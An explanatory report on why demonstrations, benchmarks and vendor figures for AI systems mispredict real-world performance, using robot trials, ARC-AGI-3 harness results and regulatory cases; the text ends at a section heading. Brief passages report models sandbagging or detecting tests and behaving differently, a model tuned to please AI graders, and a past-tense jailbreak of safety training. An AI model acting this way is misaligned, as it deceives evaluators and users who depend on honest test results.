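# Predicting How AI Systems Will Perform in Real Use from Demonstrations, Tests and Vendor Claims

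## What is being predicted, and from what evidence?

Organisations that buy, build or regulate an AI system have to judge how well it will work before anyone depends on it. A hospital wants to know whether a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will help patients on its own wards. A carmaker wants to know whether a robot can feed parts to an assembly line all year. Neither can observe this before deployment, when real users apply the system to real cases with real consequences. They have to infer it, mostly from demonstrations, test scores and the seller's figures. Psychologists, who have long used tests to choose students and employees, use the term "predictive validity" for how well a test score predicts the later outcome that people use it to predict.

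The difficulty is about as old as the field. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that in 1966 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a large part of a visual system over one summer. Researchers of that period promised machine translation and object recognition within months or years, and did not deliver. DARPA, the US military research agency that paid for much of the work, needed some way to tell whether anything had improved. In the late 1980s it adopted an approach later called the Common Task Framework, in which every team works on the same problem with the same public data, and models are scored on data they have not seen. Modern AI testing descends from that arrangement, which was meant to show a funder which methods were getting better, whereas a buyer needs to predict how a system will perform in a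 particular workplace, with its own staff, over the next year.

### The evidence, and who picks the cases

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a new robot-control model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it as a "vision-language-action" model, which takes in camera images and instructions and produces movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets, sorted them and placed them in containers, succeeding 96% of the time. Even with evidence this good, a manufacturer would find it hard to predict how such a robot would do over a year on its own line.

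The weakest evidence it might have is a staged demonstration, where the presenter chooses the cases, the conditions and usually the take. In July 2026 DeepMind released a video of the previous model, Gemini Robotics 2. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that it shows robots screwing in a lightbulb and tying up a garbage bag. DeepMind also published success rates for similar tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives them as 36% for screwing in a bulb, 44% for tying a trash bag and 92% for unscrewing a bulb. The video was not faked, but it establishes only that the robot managed each task at least once. A viewer who takes it as typical and predicts that the robot will succeed in screwing in a bulb will be wrong more often than not.

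A benchmark's builders choose the test cases, often years in advance and for no particular buyer. Freiesleben and Zezulka say a benchmark has four parts: a problem that defines what the model must predict, a standard dataset, part of which is held back for evaluation, a scoring rule, and a public ranking. Their example is MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy.

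A vendor's validation figure is the seller's own measurement of its system, on cases it gathered or selected. DeepMind's laboratory results on more than 200 tasks are an example, and they are useful because they are specific. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives the new model's success rate as 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Vendors also make claims with no measurement attached. Google DeepMind promises "human-level dexterity" on its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, without naming a task or a rate, so it is hard to see what later result could contradict the claim.

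Another kind of evidence is the customer reference, an account by an organisation that already uses the product. The seller chooses the customer, and a customer who gave the product up is unlikely to be chosen. The last kind is the pilot, a limited trial inside the organisation that may adopt the system. The adopter has at least some say in the cases, and it can make a larger commitment depend on the result. For example, Robotics &amp; Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO plans to roll out up to 1,000 robots from the same maker, Apptronik, over four years, subject to successful trials.

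The Mercedes figure comes from working car production lines, as a pilot's would, but the model's developer published it. It is therefore stronger evidence than a video, but weaker than a pilot whose full records the buyer holds.

### From a correct output to a result

People who ask whether a system "works" may mean any of several outcomes in a chain: the system produces a correct output, the output completes a task, a person acts differently because of it, and that change produces a result that the organisation or the patient cares about.

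| Outcome | Robot on a car line | Warning system in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | The robot picks the right bracket and puts it in the right place | The system flags a patient who has the condition |
| Completed task | A full container reaches the line in the right order and on time | The warning reaches a clinician while treatment can still help |
| Changed action by a user | Technicians stop sorting parts and spend the time on assembly | The clinician examines or treats the patient sooner |
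| Result | Lower cost per car, with no more stoppages or injuries | Fewer deaths or shorter stays |

Sellers and buyers routinely use evidence about an early outcome to predict a later one, even though the later one can fail when everything before it went well. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Google said automating this repetitive work could give technicians more time for complex building tasks. That is a reasonable hope about the outcome in the third row of the table, but the 96% belongs to the first row, or perhaps the second, and is not evidence of how technicians spend their day.

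Several studies have found gaps between the evidence about an AI system and how it performs in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to guide, gives examples. In one study, an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) wrote code that worked, but people still had to do significant work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Another study found that a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well a person and the model would do together. In a third, experienced programmers believed that AI was making them more productive when it was slowing them down by 19% on complex tasks.

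All of this evidence dates from before December 2025, and models have improved too much since then for the 19% figure to serve as a current estimate. The finding that programmers misjudged their own speed will probably hold up longer. It means that a satisfied customer's estimate of time saved is weak evidence unless someone also timed the work.

Measurements of later outcomes are scarce. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI over its whole period of use, cites a finding that 9% of AI-based medical tools on the US Food and Drug Administration's register have a plan for surveillance after deployment. Someone else may still study a tool without such a plan, but its maker has not committed to tracking how it performs.

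### What the 96% leaves open

DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials it ran or how fast the line moved, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, points out. To use the figure to predict a year's performance on the line, a manufacturer would need to know at least the following:

- What counted as a success. If it was one bracket in the right place, and a container holds ten, then the robot fills a whole container without error only about 66% of the time (0.96 multiplied by itself ten times, assuming that errors are independent).
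- How many attempts there were. With 24 successes in 25, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 in 1,000, it lies between roughly 95% and 97%.
- Whether the robot kept up with the line. A correct container that arrives late still stops production.
- How often a person stepped in to free a stuck part or restart the robot, and whether those attempts counted as successes.
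- Which parts it handled. The trial used metal brackets, and the same model's rates on other tasks run from 93% down to 52%. Over a year a plant may well change its parts.
- What a failure does. At 1,000 picks a day, 4% is 40 failures a day. If the robot drops a bracket and tries again, that may be tolerable; if the wrong bracket ends up in a car, it is not.
- How many hours the robot runs between breakdowns, and who repairs it.
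- How well people or a conventional machine do the same job, and at what cost.

A developer could answer some of these questions in an afternoon from its own logs, but only a long run can show breakdowns and changes of parts.

### Valid for what?

Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing from the theory of psychological testing, argue that validity belongs to the inference someone draws from a score, so the 96% is not valid or invalid by itself. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F, together with some assumptions A, imply the inference I. The same score can support one inference but not another, so judging an inference requires stating its assumptions and finding evidence for or against each.

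The most modest inference is that the model would do about as well on fresh cases of the same kind. This holds if the test cases are independent of the model (nobody trained it on them), are drawn independently from one unchanging population, and are numerous enough. Even this much is uncertain for the robot. The journalist 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of further training raised performance markedly, and that it fell only slightly on the move to the real Mercedes line. That move is the step a buyer worries about, so the remark is encouraging, but Cardenas gave no figure for the fall, and a buyer would want to know whether the training used the same brackets and bins as the trial.

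Researchers in many fields sort such worries into three types. Internal validity is whether a result is sound for the setting that produced it. In a comparison, this means that the system caused the improvement, rather than some other difference. External validity is whether the result holds for other places, people and times. Construct validity is whether the measure captures what it is supposed to stand for, such as whether "success" in the trial means what a line manager would mean by it. Freiesleben and Zezulka use a roughly parallel set for benchmarks. A generalisation inference extends a result to new cases of the same kind, an extrapolation inference to other problems, and a conceptualisation inference to a broad ability such as "image classification".

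Medical researchers also distinguish efficacy from effectiveness. A treatment has efficacy if it works under favourable conditions, with carefully chosen patients and close supervision, and effectiveness if it works in ordinary care, where patients have several illnesses and staff are busy. A robot that performs well while its developers' engineers stand beside it has shown efficacy, but the manufacturer buying it is paying for a robot that works in ordinary use.

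### Why the same accuracy can mean different things

A buyer who knows a system's exact accuracy can still mispredict how useful it will be, because usefulness also depends on how often the event it is meant to detect occurs. Hospital warning systems are the clearest example.

Such a system gives every patient a score and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom it flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Vendors often summarise performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

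Clinicians meet the system through its alerts, and what they notice is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence here is the share of patients who have the condition. Suppose a model with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used in a hospital where prevalence is 3%. Of 1,000 patients, 30 have the condition, and the model flags 18 of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 970, which is 97. So 18 of its 115 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 16%. In a second hospital, prevalence is 10%. Of 1,000 patients there, the model correctly flags 60 of the 100 who have the condition and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so its PPV is 40%.

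The model is the same in both hospitals, and its AUROC is also the same if the sick patients in the two hospitals resemble each other and the well ones do too. Yet staff in the first hospital answer more than six alerts for each real case, while staff in the second answer two and a half. A vendor that validated its model in the second hospital could report every figure honestly and still give the first a badly wrong expectation. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also tend to shift between hospitals, which makes performance harder to predict than in this example.

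### How much the prediction asks of the evidence

Predicting which of two systems is better requires the least evidence. If a test is too easy, it is too easy for both systems, so much of the error can cancel out. DeepMind's previous model never managed to close the toolbox lid, and the new one closed it 93% of the time. That is strong evidence that the new model is better at closing lids, even if neither rate would hold in a real workshop. But the errors don't always cancel out. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a buyer comparing only those scores would have seen little difference.

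A buyer may instead want to know whether a rate will rise or fall, for instance after an update or when the system moves from the laboratory to the factory. Cardenas's remark about a slight drop concerns this kind of change.

Predicting the size of the rate is harder, but most business cases depend on it, because a few percentage points can decide whether a machine pays for itself. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared safety scores for the same models in different test formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Scores differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and the size of the difference could not be predicted from one format alone. Moving from a test to a hospital ward or a factory changes much more than the question format. Developers can at least test such predictions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes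 that they state expected rates of misbehaviour before release and compare them with what users encounter.

The hardest thing to predict is how bad the rare cases will be. They barely affect an average, and a short trial may not include any. If a robot makes 300 picks without damaging anything, its true damage rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At 1,000 picks a day, that would mean about ten damaged parts daily.

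### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. They find that tests in controlled laboratory conditions often overstate practical usefulness, but they do not find that tests are worthless, and they put no single number on the gap. They give three reasons why evaluation falls short.

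Many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they are supposed to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Scores can also be too low. In some experiments, models have done worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern researchers call sandbagging.

How an AI system behaves in use depends on who the users are and what they do with its answers, so even an accurate benchmark score does not predict it by itself. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, where models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses. They quote no rate, so their description doesn't show how common such responses are.

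The remaining reason is that testers cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. General-purpose models have too many possible uses. Researchers have got past the safety training of some models by putting a harmful request in the past tense, a variation that is obvious only after someone has tried it. On a car line, the counterpart might be a bent bracket or a bin filled with the wrong part, and a year of production will include such cases whether or not the trial did.

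## Why do results before deployment tend to look better than results after it?

Several things that happen before a sale tend to push an AI system's results upward, and most of them don't require anyone to be dishonest. If tests were merely imprecise, systems would exceed their buyers' expectations about as often as they fell short. These causes also need different remedies. For example, a longer trial makes up for a shortage of cases but doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

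### Too few trials

Suppose a robot performs a task 20 times for a visiting buyer and succeeds every time. Its true failure rate, p, could still be surprisingly high. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. At 95% confidence, statisticians rule out a value of p only if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely, so the highest failure rate that they can't rule out is the solution of

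(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. A perfect run of 20 is therefore compatible with a robot that fails one time in seven.

The same reasoning gives a shortcut for any number of attempts, n. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a limit of 15% for 20 attempts, which is slightly too high, and 1% for the robot that made 300 picks without damage. The rule applies only when there were no failures. After one failure in a long trial, the upper limit is about 4.7 ÷ n.

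When failures are rare, most small samples make a system look more reliable than it is, even though small samples are unbiased on average. If a robot fails in 1% of attempts, about 82% of 20-attempt trials will contain no failures. The other 18% will contain at least one, which suggests a failure rate of at least 5%, five times the true rate. A seller who can choose which trial to publicise will choose one with no failures.

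To judge a perfect record, a buyer needs to know how many attempts there were and how much they differed. Twenty runs with the same bracket in the same light are closer to one case repeated than to 20 different cases, so counting them as 20 in the formula makes the robot look safer than the evidence supports.

### Picking the winner

Choosing the best of several noisy results creates a bias even when every result is reported honestly. Suppose a buyer tests ten products on 100 cases each, and every product has a true accuracy of 80%. By chance alone, their scores will vary around 80% with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

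The buyer then picks the product with the highest score. The highest score falls below a given level only if all ten scores do, so if each score has probability F of falling below that level, the highest does with probability F¹⁰. This probability is 0.5 when F is about 0.933. On a normal curve, 93.3% of values lie below a point 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so this is the median of the highest score. Its average is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations, because the highest score is occasionally very high. The winner therefore scores about 80 + (1.54 × 4), or 86%.

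In use, the winning product will be right 80% of the time, like the nine that the buyer rejected. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of what was for sale. The bias grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of test cases. With 100 equally good products, the winner would score about 90%. With ten products and 1,000 cases each, it would score about 82%. If the products differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, and a buyer who knows how many products were tested can estimate how much.

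Much of this selection happens before a buyer sees the product. A developer keeps the best of several training runs, the marketing department quotes the most flattering benchmark, and a presenter shows the best take, as sellers of enterprise software did in staged demonstrations long before generative AI. Testing the selected system again on new cases gives a score without upward bias, because the luck that helped it get selected does not carry over, provided that nobody discards the new score for being disappointing.

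### Help from the setup

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). The test, run by ARC Prize, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The perfect score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

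Fuller results exist for the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two versions of the "harness", the software that connects a model to the games. In the standard version, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted version, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

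| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9%, the best of the twelve, without mentioning the setup. Choosing the best effort level added little to the score, since the six adapted scores average 98.3%, while the setup added between 36 and 80 points, depending on the effort level. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published both figures on the day of the launch.

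Each score depends on the setup as well as the model, so neither is the "real" one. OpenAI had already argued this in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported much better results with retained reasoning and condensed histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technology around it, while ARC Prize replied that a uniform setup keeps comparisons fair. Both points are sound. The standard setup is better for comparing two models under identical conditions, but a test meant to predict how a product will perform should use the buyer's own setup. A company whose software discards the model's reasoning after each step should not expect anything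 like 99.9%.

A seller usually tests its product in the setup that suits it best, which normally inflates the results. The vendor's engineers can also inflate them, because they know how to word the instructions, which settings to change and when to restart a stuck run, and most of them leave after the sale. The simplest check is for the buyer's staff to repeat the test in the buyer's own software and log every time someone from the vendor steps in.

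### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train language models on vast amounts of public text, which may include a published test and its answers, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a certain kind of question without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions in the test. It will get all of that fifth right and 70% of the rest, for a score of 76%. On a buyer's own unpublished questions of the same kind, it will score 70%.

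Test builders can reduce the problem by keeping questions secret. ARC Prize reports leading scores only on question sets it has not made public, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on earlier tests in the same series. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from a set that ARC Prize calls semi-private. The questions can't be kept completely secret when a model runs on its developer's servers, because testers have to send them there.

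A score can also rise without any leak if a developer trains a model on thousands of puzzles in the style of a well-known test. The score then partly measures practice in that style. Companies tuned products to tests long before language models existed. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a 1990s dispute over Sun Microsystems' results on CaffeineMark, a software benchmark. It also cites Volkswagen's diesel cars, which contained software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. Some AI models can likewise detect that they are being tested, which may change how they behave.

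Contamination, which means the model saw test questions during training, almost always makes a forecast too optimistic. Testers can detect it with new questions written after the model's training ended. If the model does much worse on these than on old questions of the same difficulty, it had probably seen the old ones. But the new questions may simply be harder, so a good tester will compare the difficulty of the two sets by giving both to people.

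### A different mix of cases

Distribution shift, a difference between the cases in a test and those in use, can lower accuracy even if neither the model nor the individual cases change. Suppose a system that reads invoices is right on 97% of printed invoices and 77% of handwritten ones. On a test set with 10% handwritten invoices, its accuracy is 95%. At a company where 40% are handwritten, its accuracy is 89%. The 95% average was correct for the test set, but it hid the system's weakness on handwriting, which matters more to this company than to most. The company could have calculated the 89% in advance if it had known the two rates separately.

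More often, some of the cases are of a kind that the developers never trained the system on. Students in Norway built a detector of AI-written text for an undergraduate thesis, and trained it on research abstracts, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT. They then measured it on texts that they had kept out of training. It classified academic text with 98.3% accuracy. On non-academic text their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the detector caught only 53.2% of the texts that AI had written. These figures appear in the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, a company that later sold access to the detector. (The FTC is the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising.)

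Most shifts reduce performance, because developers improve a system until it works on the data they have, and it is likely to work less well on other data. But a buyer whose cases are easier than those in the test will see better results. A fairly small sample of the buyer's own cases can reveal a large change in either direction. On 50 marketing texts, a detector with 98.3% accuracy should make about one mistake, and one with 74.5% accuracy should make about 13.

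However, a sample taken today may not represent next year's use. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that data change over time, users adapt their behaviour to a system's outputs, and people use products in ways their makers never intended. For example, a student who knows that a teacher uses a detector will edit an essay until it passes, and a test on essays written before the detector was introduced could not include essays edited in this way.

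### Measuring a stand-in

Many outcomes that buyers care about are slow or expensive to measure, so testers measure a proxy, something easier to measure that they expect to go along with the outcome. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026), which collects 28 cases of AI systems that tested well but disappointed in use, calls the resulting error "proxy displacement". In one case, a program selected patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost an insurer. People who receive less treatment cost less, however ill they are, and the program enrolled too few Black patients, a problem that better cost predictions would not have solved.

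Their examples from software include GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. Developers commonly score such tools by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes automatic checks. In a study of an early version of Copilot, about 40% of the solutions contained security vulnerabilities. That rate is too old to apply to current models, but pass@k still misses security holes when the checks only test whether a program gives the right output.

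Measuring too early is a related mistake. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe educational tools that help students finish a task but not remember the material or apply it elsewhere. A vendor could truthfully report that students finish tasks faster with such a tool, when the school wanted them to learn the material.

Mondal and Bhardwaj were looking for failures, so their 28 cases show how a gap arises but not how common it is. Goodhart's law gives a more general reason to expect proxy measures to overstate performance. Once people optimise a measure, it becomes a worse guide to what they wanted. A score can rise because the product has become more useful or because it has become better at whatever else earns points, and picking the version with the highest score favours both. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews new models, finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate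 highly, which may not be what the user meant. He reports that most of the feedback on the model was negative, even though it had just become the first to complete ARC-AGI-3. This is one reviewer's reading of other people's reactions, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more work to do on making its new models "nice to work with".

A proxy that nobody has optimised may make a system look better or worse than it is. To find out how far to trust a proxy, an evaluator has to measure it and the real outcome on the same cases at least once, and see whether they correlate. For a coding tool, this might mean asking security engineers to inspect 200 programs that passed the automatic checks.

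### What the test leaves out

A typical test gives the system a complete, tidy input and scores its answer. In deployment, other software has to collect the input first, and a correct answer still has to lead to action and a result. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that a benchmark gives a limited view because the model is one component in a chain that also includes data collection, infrastructure and people's decisions, any of which can fail.

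Losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose a hospital model is right 95% of the time when it has all the data it needs, the data arrive in time for 95% of patients, 98% of the warnings reach a clinician, and clinicians act on 80% of those. If these rates are independent, the whole chain works for 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.80 of patients, or about 71%. A vendor that reports 95% has measured its model correctly, but that figure doesn't include the other three steps.

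Historical tests tend to hide the fact that data in live systems changes while people are using it. A laboratory result may be missing at nine in the morning and present at noon, and an item may sell out after an agent finds it but before the agent can order it. A tester who works from last year's finished records gives the model information it would not yet have had in live use.

Users can push the result either way. Some will ignore good advice or accept bad advice, while others will catch errors that the test counted as failures. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring people for this reason. They define an AI system's utility as

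U = C_after − C_before

where C is a person's ability to achieve a goal, such as the quality of their decisions or how much they retain. "Before" can mean the person's ability before they ever used the system, which shows whether they have learned anything lasting, or their ability without it at the same date, which shows how much it is helping at the moment. The two can have opposite signs. A programmer might be faster with an assistant than without it, yet slower without it than a year earlier. In their invented example of a company with 5,000 engineers, the vendor's evidence is an 89% pass@k score and 32% faster completion of tasks. Neither figure would tell the company whether its security engineers had spent the saved time repairing what the assistant wrote.

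These losses are hard to detect from outside the workplace. Silent running, in which the system processes live cases but staff can't see its output, will uncover missing and late data. The organisation also needs a pilot to learn how staff will respond to the output, which silent running can't show.

### Honest optimism and unsupported claims

All of these mechanisms can mislead even a sincere seller, and competition makes them worse. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that the race to release products rewards high scores on existing benchmarks and discourages the slower work of finding out how a system behaves. But a sound measurement that fails to transfer to real use is different from a claim the seller had no evidence for. Two American cases show how authorities have tried to distinguish them.

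Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised the Norwegian students' detector as 98.3% accurate. The students had reported that figure for academic text, along with much lower results for other text. Workado's customers were mainly marketers and other writers. According to the FTC, the company had not built or trained the model, and had not tested it on the sort of text its customers submitted. It also told customers that the model was trained on material including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the students had used only research abstracts. The FTC alleged that the advertised figure was false, misleading or unsubstantiated.

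Workado settled with the FTC without admitting or denying the allegations, and the commissioners approved the order 3–0. The *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 forbids Workado to make claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must also keep records of its tests, including how it prevented overlap between training and test data and why the test data suited the product's expected uses. These last two requirements address contamination and distribution shift. In an email required by the order, Workado told customers that it had stopped making the claims and would not make others that it couldn't prove. Two advocacy groups had asked the FTC to require independent testing as well, but it declined, saying that the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint.

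The FTC's own April 2025 announcement was not entirely accurate. It gave the detector's accuracy on general text as 53% and quoted an official who compared it to a coin toss. According to the complaint, however, the detector caught 53.2% of AI-written texts, and its best overall accuracy was 74.5%. If both figures come from the same test, and half of its texts were AI-written, the detector correctly passed about 96% of human-written texts, while a coin toss would have passed half. The product was still much worse than advertised, but the difference matters to a teacher worried about false accusations.

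The case of Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions, is less clear-cut. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same threshold. According to HIPAA Journal, it used "hallucination" to mean incorrect or misleading output. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the settlement carried no financial penalty but required Pieces to disclose more clearly how it describes its products' performance and what harm they could cause.

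Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had represented its error rate correctly. It said it signed the agreement to advance discussion of how to oversee clinical AI, and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The strength of the accusation does vary within the release. In the version emailed to subscribers, the Office of the Texas Attorney General wrote in one sentence that investigators found deceptive claims, but in another only that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals".

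If the rate is per summary, the rule of three implies that supporting "fewer than 1 in 100,000" at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 reviewed summaries with no severe errors. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to review, but qualified people would have had to check a great many of them and agree on what counted as severe. Fierce Healthcare reports neither a count of reviewed summaries from the company nor a competing error rate from the attorney general, so an outsider cannot tell how far the claim was from the truth.

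A forecaster can adjust an optimistic measurement for a small sample or an unusual setup, but cannot do the same with an unsupported claim. A forecaster could not turn Workado's 98.3% into an estimate for marketing copy, because no one had measured it on anything like marketing copy. The 74.5% that the company left out was the useful evidence.

### When deployment beats the test

Test results can also understate how well AI will perform in deployment, most obviously when the test is old. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup was current in July 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same setup, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3%. A company that used the 7.8% in July to reject an idea or to plan a deployment for the following year would have been far too pessimistic.

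Even people who build tests can mispredict how AI systems will perform. Before ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people to work out an unfamiliar game. It had tested about 500 members of the public for comparison. Six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra, running on an adapted setup, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

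Better tools can have a similar effect without a new model, as the two settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test can also be deliberately harder than the job. Its builders may fill it with difficult cases to tell the best models apart, while most office work is routine and managers can give the system only the tasks it does well.

An upgrade is not always an improvement for a particular buyer, though. Mowshowitz considers GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent but poor at working out what its user wants, a problem he had thought was in the past. If an organisation wrote its procedures around an older model, some of them may stop working after an upgrade.

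Staff also get better at using a system over several months, as they learn which tasks to hand over and which answers to check, and reorganise their work accordingly. The experienced programmers whom AI slowed down by 19% were measured at one point in that process. A two-week trial includes most of the effort of learning to use a system and very little of the benefit.

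## What happened after enterprise software was sold on demonstrations and promises?

For decades, large organisations have relied on demonstrations and promises when buying the software that runs their payroll, billing and customer records. Most of these systems contained no AI, but their buyers faced much the same problem as AI buyers do today, and enough time has passed to see how the purchases turned out. A few ended in lawsuits or public inquiries that revealed the seller's emails or the buyer's test results. Researchers have compared the budget with the final cost for thousands of others.

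### A demonstration that nobody could re-examine

In 2005 Waste Management, an American rubbish-collection company, wanted a new system to manage its revenue, and the German company SAP offered a product called Waste and Recycling. ITBusiness.ca reports that Waste Management later filed a complaint in a Texas court, alleging that SAP's executives and engineers had demonstrated the software in Walldorf, Germany, that June and described it as mature. Waste Management said SAP also promised that the product would work "out of the box", without customisation, and could be running throughout the company within 18 months. Waste Management signed the contract that October.

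Waste Management alleged that SAP had shown it a mock-up. It said SAP's installation team found gaps between the product and the company's needs almost immediately, and that SAP's developers had known of them before the sale. A pilot in New Mexico, due in December 2006, was still far from finished when Waste Management sued in March 2008. According to the complaint, SAP had by then concluded that the software could not serve the whole company and had proposed building a new version, which would have delayed completion from December 2007 to some time in 2010. Waste Management said it had spent more than $100 million.

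All of this is Waste Management's account. SAP contested the fraud claim. According to Computerworld, SAP said Waste Management had not defined its requirements accurately or on time, and had not given the project enough knowledgeable staff with the power to make decisions.

The demonstration system could have settled much of the argument. Waste Management had been asking for a copy since mid-2008, but SAP told the court that it had kept the system only until August or September 2006. Computerwoche reports that SAP said it had searched extensively and wanted the system at least as much as Waste Management did, because it would help disprove the fraud claim. SAP did hand over its demonstration scripts and hundreds of emails. A script records what a presenter planned to show, but it can't establish whether working software produced it.

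No court decided whether the demonstration was fake. SAP and Waste Management settled in 2010, SAP made a single cash payment, and the court dismissed the case. The terms were confidential, but SAP later sued one of its insurers over the bill, and Computerwoche's report on that lawsuit put the settlement at $80 million. Waste Management had been seeking more than $1 billion. An $80 million payment suggests that SAP saw a real risk of losing, but it does not prove the allegation, because companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

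In 2008 Ray Wang, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CFO magazine that buyers could protect themselves by asking whether a feature belonged to the current product or a future release, and whether someone had built it just for the demonstration. He also suggested recording the demonstration on video. A buyer of AI should also record the model version, instructions and settings, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone disputes what it did.

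### A timetable with no analysis behind it

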